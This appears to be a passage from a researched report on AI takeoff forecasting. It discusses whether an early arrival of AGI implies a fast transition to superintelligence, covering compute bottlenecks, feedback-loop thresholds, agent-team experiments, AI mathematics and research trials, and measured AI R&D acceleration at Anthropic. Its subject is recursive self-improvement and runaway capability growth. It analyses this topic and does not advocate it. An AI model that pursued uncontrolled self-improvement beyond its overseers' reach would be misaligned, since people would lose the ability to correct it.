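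A third link emerged when a reader of the model changed how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, a setting that should mainly affect the date of the automated coder. The time from the automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the project suspected that this was because computing power grows more slowly at later dates. To test this, the member moved the automated coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, first with the reader's setting and then by making time horizons double more slowly today. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times.

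In this model, the date itself affects the speed. An automated coder that arrives in 2040 starts with more chips than one that arrives in 2030, but its developer adds new ones at a slower rate. In these runs, the slower growth evidently outweighs the larger stock. Altman claims the opposite, that a later AGI would mean a faster takeoff.

Kokotajlo, who helped to build the model, isn't sure the model's correlation is right. Part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because there will be vast amounts of computing power by then. He also expects the first methods that reach the key thresholds to use computation inefficiently, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about particular parameters.

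The model's dates aren't robust either. METR finds that changing one parameter, whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR considers time horizon too poorly defined to settle this parameter and would rather measure directly how much AI speeds up research. By the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The effect on his takeoff forecast depends on which parameters caused the change.

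### Whether chips would hold back automated research

A software intelligence explosion requires AI labor to replace the other inputs to research. Labor may not be enough, because researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. If the elasticity is above one, labor and chips are substitutes, and unlimited labor can produce unlimited research on a fixed number of chips. If it is below one, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips limits how much research any amount of labor can produce.

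The further the elasticity is below one, the lower the ceiling. If chips and labor start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers can only double the pace of research. If it is 0.87, roughly the value in the AI Futures Model, they can multiply the pace by almost 90. The project's estimates of how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research range from a factor of 2 to about 200, so its members don't claim to know whether the bottleneck is severe.

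Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity by fitting two versions of the same model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips and labor are substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the second, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more chips each year as the most advanced models get larger.

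The two results have opposite implications for takeoff, and the data don't show which version is right. Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they have if ideas that work in small models usually work in large ones. But if they have to test ideas at full scale, each generation of AI makes the next round of research more expensive.

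Better research taste can ease the bottleneck by getting more from each experiment, which is why the AI Futures Model makes taste the main driver of its fastest takeoffs. Lifland also expects that companies with vast amounts of AI labor would shift to research that needs fewer chips. But taste can't replace experiments altogether, and nobody has measured how much it can reduce the need for them.

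The bottleneck probably affects the date much less than it affects takeoff. Companies have been adding researchers and chips at similar rates, so chips haven't become nearly as scarce relative to researchers as they would if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold. Two worlds could therefore reach AGI in the same year, after almost identical histories, but have very different takeoffs because chips and labor are substitutes in one and complements in the other.

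### How strong the feedback loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to bring these pieces together. It avoids modeling the whole takeoff by asking whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The paper defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no further growth in human labor or training compute, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Fully automated research doesn't guarantee either, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

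Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research, which plays the same role as r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Research staff and experimental computing power have also each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at one. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and on that scale the third quantity is about 6.5. The product is therefore greater than one if each additional point on the index increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

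For comparison, they estimate how much AI has helped so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6, so the loop isn't strong enough.

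The 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making engineers four times as productive multiplies research effort by less than four, since experiments still need chips. But the 9% is an average over a period when AI went from little help to a lot, so the latest point on the index may bring a larger gain than the average one. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

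The threshold is just as uncertain. A more recent estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 22%. With current data, the calculation can't establish whether AI is above or below the threshold.

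Even if AI crosses the line, it may not stay there. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model, the others come to account for most of the computation. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in a training run. If AI makes only one of them a million times as efficient, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Such a growth spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the second process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

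The acceleration could also be narrow. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, and algorithms are easier to test than most human work. AI might improve much faster at programming and mathematics while its other abilities improve at the old pace. The takeoff would then be fast as measured by AI's skill at AI research, but superintelligence, which requires skill at virtually all cognitive tasks, might still be years away.

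A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two effects of better technology. Efficiency lets the same chips do more research, and capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. In this model, tasks can't easily replace each other, so efficiency alone isn't enough. In the extreme case where every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and people must do 10% of them, infinitely fast AI can make research at most ten times as fast. Halving the human share raises the limit to 20 times. The model describes when AI can replace human researchers, but it leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't cover whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion.

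### Which assumptions also change the date

Some of the assumptions that speed up the transition also bring AGI forward, others delay it, and several do neither.

| Assumption | Change that speeds up the transition | Effect of the same change on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to train AGI | Less | Earlier |
| Gap between useful AI and AGI, for a fixed total | Narrower | Later |
| Growth in chips and spending | Faster | Earlier |
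| Return to research effort | Higher | Earlier, especially if AI already does much of the research |
| Growth of research taste with effective compute | Faster | Little, unless coding ability improves faster too |
| Need for chips in experiments | Weaker | Little while people do most of the research |
| Best possible algorithms | Further away | Little |

The factors in the first two rows mostly affect the period before AGI, and those in the last three mostly affect the period after it. The models can therefore link the date fairly strongly to the length of Davidson's takeoff but give much less information about the time from AGI to superintelligence. Growth in chips and the return to research effort matter in both periods, so they are the most likely to connect an early AGI to a fast transition to superintelligence.

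Training compute may instead link a later arrival to a faster takeoff. Some research suggests that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough computing power to use them. If AI automated its own research early, it might quickly discover excellent algorithms and then have to wait for bigger computers. A late AGI would have bigger computers from the start, so its takeoff could be faster. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because companies kept building bigger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find algorithms that suit smaller runs.

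### What a correlation inside a model can show

Each run of the AI Futures Model starts with values drawn from ranges that the forecasters chose partly from data and partly by guesswork. A correlation across thousands of runs therefore shows what follows from their beliefs. More runs make the percentage more precise but add no evidence about AI. Kokotajlo suspects that a late AGI would be less efficient and have more room to improve. If the forecasters had assumed this, the correlation could have been weaker or even negative.

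The models also don't independently confirm each other, because Davidson built on Cotra's report, the AI Futures Project built on Davidson's work and METR's data, and several models share the assumption that ideas become harder to find at a steady rate. No model has been tested against a real takeoff. Their date forecasts can at least be checked against whether AGI arrives when predicted. The correlation between date and speed is harder to check, because there will be at most one arrival date and one takeoff to observe.

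The correlation is still useful to someone who accepts the assumptions. It shows that the forecasters' beliefs about coding, research taste and automation imply some link between early dates and fast takeoffs, which they might not have noticed otherwise, and it measures the size of that link. If they learned that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027, they should roughly double their probability that b is as low as in *AI 2027*, from 17% to 35%. But b leaves out growth in chips and improvements in coding, so these probabilities don't translate directly into how many months or years a takeoff would last.

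The correlation can't show that changing the date would change the speed, because a delay wouldn't alter the returns to research effort. The test with the two routes to 2040 is better evidence, because it changed the date without changing the later stages of the model. But its result comes from the forecasters' projection that growth in computing power will slow, and a government that delayed AGI might also change how many chips companies buy.

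The models are most informative when they identify something that people can measure before AGI arrives. If AI companies published how much each new system added to their research output, forecasters could revise the date and the speed together, without inferring one from the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials to measure how much a more capable AI raises researchers' productivity. A company could test whether chips are a bottleneck by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, using AI labor in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

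## Experiments on groups of people and of AI systems

Whether a million AGIs would amount to a superintelligence depends partly on how much efficiency they lose by dividing up the work. The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of 0.5 for coders, which is a guess. Researchers can test such guesses on a small scale by giving the same task to one person or AI system and to a group.

### Groups of people

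Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, they randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In the first part, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did the same tasks.

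Woolley and colleagues found that groups of people who did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others too. They called the common factor "c", for collective intelligence. It wasn't strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. If the same is true of AI, a team of copies of a very intelligent system could still perform only moderately well, and better organization could improve a team without improving its members.

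However, the experiment compared groups of at most five people with each other, not with individuals working alone. It therefore doesn't test whether a group can do something that its best member can't.

Later work partly supports the finding. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a replication with new tasks, a single factor accounted for 49% of the variation in scores among groups that met in person and 41% among groups that communicated only by text, as AI agents usually do.

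But c may not predict much beyond the tests that measure it. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on separate tasks, so c explained only about 7% of the differences between groups. Only four studies, covering 366 groups, controlled for the members' own intelligence. Members' intelligence predicted even less, with a correlation of 0.06, but that figure came from five samples, which *High-performing teams*, a later study, considers too few for a reliable estimate. It also cites a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who argued that a single factor fits only well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity seem to draw on several separate group abilities, and much of AI research involves such tasks.

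In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played White in an internet game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each of Black's moves by plurality vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, but wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The World Team played far better than its average member could have. But it didn't beat the best individual, and its strength may not have come from its numbers. Any group of 50,000 chess enthusiasts includes some experts, and if most people vote for what the experts recommend, the team plays about as well as the experts do. A million copies of one average player would have no expert to follow. The team also had a full day for each move, so the game is no evidence that a crowd can think quickly.

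### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents in a team either worked separately and pooled their answers, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or reported to a coordinator and also had some direct discussion. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less computing to use.

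| Tasks | Success of a single agent | Success of the best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% |

Other kinds of team often did worse. In Minecraft, agents that worked separately succeeded 17% of the time, a rate 70% lower than a single agent's. Across all the tasks and all four kinds of team, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

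Financial analysis gained the most because it splits easily into separate tasks. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to take these topics one at a time and studied none of them in depth.

The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used computing power that the team needed for planning.

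The finance result is better than the simple model of the parallelization penalty allows. In that model, N agents sharing the computing power of one do N^(p−1) times the work of the single agent, which is always a loss when p is below one. The model treats work as uniform, so it leaves out the benefit of letting each agent concentrate on one part of a problem. A single exponent for all AI research could therefore underestimate how well some of the work parallelizes and overestimate it for the rest.

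Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the office tasks were an exception. Kim and colleagues found this pattern more statistically robust than any other in their data. By this rule, AGIs would gain little from teamwork on ordinary professional tasks, since one of them would usually succeed alone. But the case for a collective superintelligence concerns tasks at which a single AGI usually fails, which fall below the threshold.

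Coordination adds many turns to a task. A single agent took about seven turns per task. Teams took 11 if their members worked separately, 26 to 28 with either debate or a coordinator, and 44 with both. Kim and colleagues also estimate that a single agent achieved between 1.6 and five times as much success per token as the teams did. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their statement that every design used the same number of reasoning tokens, so the number of turns is the safer measure.

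They also cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, which reports a 15-fold increase in token use. This figure doesn't measure the coordination penalty alone, because the token budget wasn't fixed and some of the extra tokens went to extra work.

Fixing the budget has the opposite drawback. The experiment then shows whether a developer should split a given amount of computing power among several agents, but a developer with a million AGIs would have far more computing power than one agent could use. A team that did worse per token could still achieve more in total. The experiment is most relevant to a developer that is short of chips.

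### From nine agents to a million

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of teams on one set of tasks, from one agent to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, debating teams peaked at a smaller size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in the number of tokens used to build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and the total rose with every agent added. That study measured token use, though, and a larger team could be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or built something better.

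The number of turns in Kim and colleagues' experiments grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size. Their curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten and, if extended to a million agents, about 60 billion turns, or 60,000 for each agent. But the largest team in these experiments had nine agents, while a collective of AGIs could have a million or more, and no sensible developer would let a million copies all talk to each other. The curve is a good reason to expect that a large AI collective would need something like departments and managers, but not to expect that it would fail once it had them.

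Mixing different models didn't help these teams much. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. This weakens the concern that a collective of AGIs would be held back by consisting of copies, at least on this kind of task. However, the researchers tried only 13 mixed teams, and every model they used dates from 2025 or earlier.

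### Many attempts at the same problem

A developer can avoid the cost of coordination by having each copy attempt the whole problem alone. This is called repeated sampling. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Somebody still has to pick out the right answer. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and the developer uses the first answer that passes a check. The table compares a perfect check with one that passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones.

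| Attempts | Chance of a right answer with a perfect check | Chance with the imperfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 17% |

Out of 1,000 attempts, about ten are right, but the imperfect check passes about 50 wrong ones as well, so the developer has a 17% chance of picking a right answer from those that pass. Another thousand attempts would add right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the chance would stay at 17% until the check improves.

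Without a way to check answers, the developer can choose the most common one. This works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, groups of agents improved steadily as agents were added and reached 89% with five, which Kim and colleagues attribute to voting. But if 1% of attempts give the right answer and 5% make the same mistake, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose the mistake. On long tasks, an early error also affects every later step, and a vote at the end can't repair it.

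### Open problems with a reliable check

Mathematics comes close to having a perfect check, because a computer can verify any proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test that uses Lean and 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs Erdős's many hundreds of problems, picked ones he considered both important and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

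A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also describes less systematic attempts in which Astra had larger budgets and various set-ups. Including these attempts, it solved five of the problems at least once. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and each of the other two in one of three. But it solved none of the 56 other problems in 172 completed attempts. If each of those attempts had even a 2% chance of success, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one success.

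Repetition therefore helped only with the few problems that Astra could sometimes solve. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so 11 times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Part of that gain came from longer attempts. One of the extra solutions came from the official run but didn't count there, because it cost $405 after Epoch AI had metered Astra at a cheaper model's prices.

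Copies of one model also sometimes found different arguments for the same result. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of another also contain three. Its two disproofs of a third are essentially the same.

Even in mathematics, a reliable check can be expensive. An OpenAI model's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original could cite. Astra may have found correct arguments for some of the other problems but run out of money before it could put them into Lean.

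According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 problems that Astra had attempted repeatedly without success. So some of those 56 were solvable, though not with a few more attempts by Astra at a similar price. Because the count includes solutions found by anyone using any method, we can't use it to separate the effect of a better model from that of much more computing power.

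### Research that is hard to check

Research also involves deciding which questions to ask and what would count as an answer, and no program can verify those decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that make a model unreliable. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

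They rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, fixing problems with their chips and compiling complete papers. People only repaired a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

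Poor judgment caused most of the failures. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking their approach. They could have started over with fresh copies that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unused.

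Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or computing power would have changed much, but pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced much worse papers. This suggests that the agents were limited more by how well they reasoned than by how long they worked. However, the experiment didn't test whether a hundred separate attempts at the same question might have produced a good one.

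A developer who tried that would need a way to find the good paper. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. AI might therefore already be better at judging research than at doing it, but both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognizes quality or rejects everything. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Human reviewers are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. A company could therefore get some AI-written papers accepted just by submitting enough of them.

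The experiment was limited to two questions, and the graders, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. Several lead researchers are also known, as they disclose, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They did repeat one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That model also failed to produce a new contribution, although it used better data and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

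Neither these agents nor Astra is human-level in the relevant sense, because they are better than most professionals at some tasks and much worse at others. An AGI would have the research judgment that Opus 4.8 lacked, so the two rejected papers don't show that a group of AGIs would fail at open-ended research. Astra's proofs don't show that a group of human-level minds can exceed human level either, because a single copy of Astra can already solve problems that expert mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A direct test would require AI that matches professionals at essentially everything, and by Bostrom's measure the takeoff will already have begun when such AI exists.

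## What the record of AI progress shows

No general takeoff has happened yet, but AI has overtaken people at many individual tasks, and researchers have measured how long it took. If early arrival went with fast transitions, AI should have gone from beginner to champion fastest at the tasks it mastered first.

### From beginner to champion, one task at a time

Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) measures the time programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the best player. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and by 1987 programs were better than beginners. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, so the crossing took more than 30 years.

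AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks. The table also includes a more recent case, the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The years are approximate except those for Go and *Slay the Spire*.

| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner, around 1960 | Superhuman, 1990s | Over 30 years |
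| Chess | Beginner, late 1950s | Superhuman, 2000s | About 50 years |
| ImageNet (labeling photographs) | Untrained person, around 2012 | Trained person, around 2015 | 3 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, around 2000 | High professional, around 2019 | About 20 years |
| *Slay the Spire* | Struggling to win, early 2026 | Winning over 90% of games at base difficulty, October 2026 | 6 months |

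The three board games show no clear link between how early AI mastered a game and how quickly it crossed the range of human skill. AI mastered draughts before chess and crossed the range faster, as the argument from difficulty would suggest. But it mastered Go last, and may have crossed the range faster than it did in chess. The times for draughts and Go are only lower bounds, so even this ranking is uncertain.

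The other three crossings started later and took less time, but their ranges are narrower. An untrained person labeling photographs is already good at recognizing objects, and winning *Slay the Spire* at base difficulty doesn't make an AI better than the best players. A selection effect also makes recent crossings look faster than they are on average. A task that AI first attempted in 2020 can appear in a table like this only if AI crossed the range in about six years, so tasks that started then and will take 30 years are missing.

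Even if later crossings from beginner to champion are faster, the reason could be increased spending. Suppose a crossing requires a millionfold increase in computation. If the available computation doubles every two years, the crossing takes 40 years. If it grows fivefold a year, because companies are spending more as well as buying better chips, the crossing takes less than nine. Developers who started in the 2010s had the faster growth for most of the way, unlike those who started in the 1950s.

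The dates also depend on judgment. Early Go programs had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments, so Grace relies partly on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote one of the best-known programs. The end of a range is also hard to date, because one victory doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, about 40 years after the first full chess programs, so a crossing of 50 years must end well after that match. For Go, Grace looks at AlphaGo's next version, which won 89 of 100 games against the May 2017 version. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should have won more than half.

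A takeoff starts at a professional's level, so the upper part of the human range in each game is the better comparison. A chess program first earned a master's rating in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue's victory. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015 and Ke Jie 19 months later. Go programs reached this level later and crossed the rest of the range much faster, but AlphaGo also had a new method and far more computation. No chess or Go program did any of the research that improved its successors, so these cases show how fast people can push AI past human level without the feedback loop that most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on.

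### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, most of them outside AI. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 120 units at once, the jump counted as 120 years of progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that pass its strictest test, clearly delivering more than a century of progress on some measure. Five more clearly delivered between ten and 100 years. AI Impacts counts 53 events that were smaller than the top ten or less certain. The most dramatic example is the first nuclear weapons, which Grace estimated in 2015 to represent roughly 6,000 years of progress in one step.

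Large jumps therefore happen, but rarely. The study doesn't give a reliable probability of one, because AI Impacts searched for jumps instead of picking technologies at random. AI Impacts also didn't test whether technologies that arrive earlier are more likely to jump.

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, which also makes it hard for a fast-moving technology to have one. For something that improves 1% a year, a threefold jump equals about 110 years of progress. For something that already grows fivefold a year, as Davidson expects effective compute to do, a thousandfold jump equals only about four years and wouldn't make either list. AI could therefore go from human level to superintelligence within a year without a discontinuity in this sense. The study is much weaker evidence about how long takeoff will last than about whether progress will be gradual or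 sudden.

Grace gives several reasons why software might be an exception to the usual smooth progress. A single insight can greatly improve a program, and developers can use it at once without building a factory. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that results could change abruptly even if the inputs grow smoothly. The brains of human ancestors grew and improved in small steps until humans could do things that no other animal could. The supplement also concedes that nobody knows how far today's AI is from such a threshold. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff for this reason has no basis for predicting when it will happen, so the argument can't show that an early arrival means a fast transition.

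### A faster pace since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks progress across many tasks at once. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. These are some of the models that led the index when they came out.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
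| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 2026 | 174 |

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. It later separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from older kinds of models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for the older kinds.

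This acceleration doesn't look like the start of a feedback loop. It coincided with a new method that people had developed, at a time when AI did little AI research. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best scores closely followed a straight line. If AI had been increasingly speeding up its own development during those 21 months, the line should have curved upward.

AI progress may have started to speed up. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models on Epoch AI's index. That trend predicted about 168 points for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, and the new score is at the very top of that interval. Scores rose by 24 points from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. But a single strong model can't establish a new trend, and Globaia,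 a site that charts the index, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI recalculates them.

The index's scale is also arbitrary, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that AI improves at a constant speed in every sense. A gain of 14 points could be a larger improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom. While the index rose linearly, METR's time horizon grew exponentially. The time horizon used here is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half of the time.

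METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The estimate rose after METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. The post predicts that the fast growth will be temporary. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, used little of developers' computing power at first, so they could increase it quickly. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, is a 50-fold increase. Once the share is that large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's total computing power. The post predicts that this limit will slow progress in 2026 or 2027.

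Time horizons can no longer show whether that slowdown has happened. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level. Measuring a horizon of 200 hours requires tasks that take a person five working weeks, and people to do them for comparison. This problem has arisen just as AI has become good enough to speed up research. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure.

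### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies can measure their own acceleration more directly, but for most of 2026 the public had to rely on what they chose to report. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code and not their quality. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report early in the year, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the framing was flawed and people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

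Anthropic concluded in an August 2026 report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

METR reached a higher estimate three months later. Its staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they also held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,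 though a factor of 1.3 or three wouldn't have surprised them.

The main evidence that progress has recently sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 with models from every developer included. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

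Unreleased models help to explain why the public index looks so straight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a constant rate with one upward step, but that the internal models can't. But companies have models for months before releasing them, so adding unreleased models only at the recent end would make progress look faster than it is. At 14 points a year, a four-month head start adds almost five points. METR's data included an unreleased model from 2022, but one early model may not be enough to correct for this.

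METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It is less sure about the beginning of the period, when factors other than AI probably contributed.

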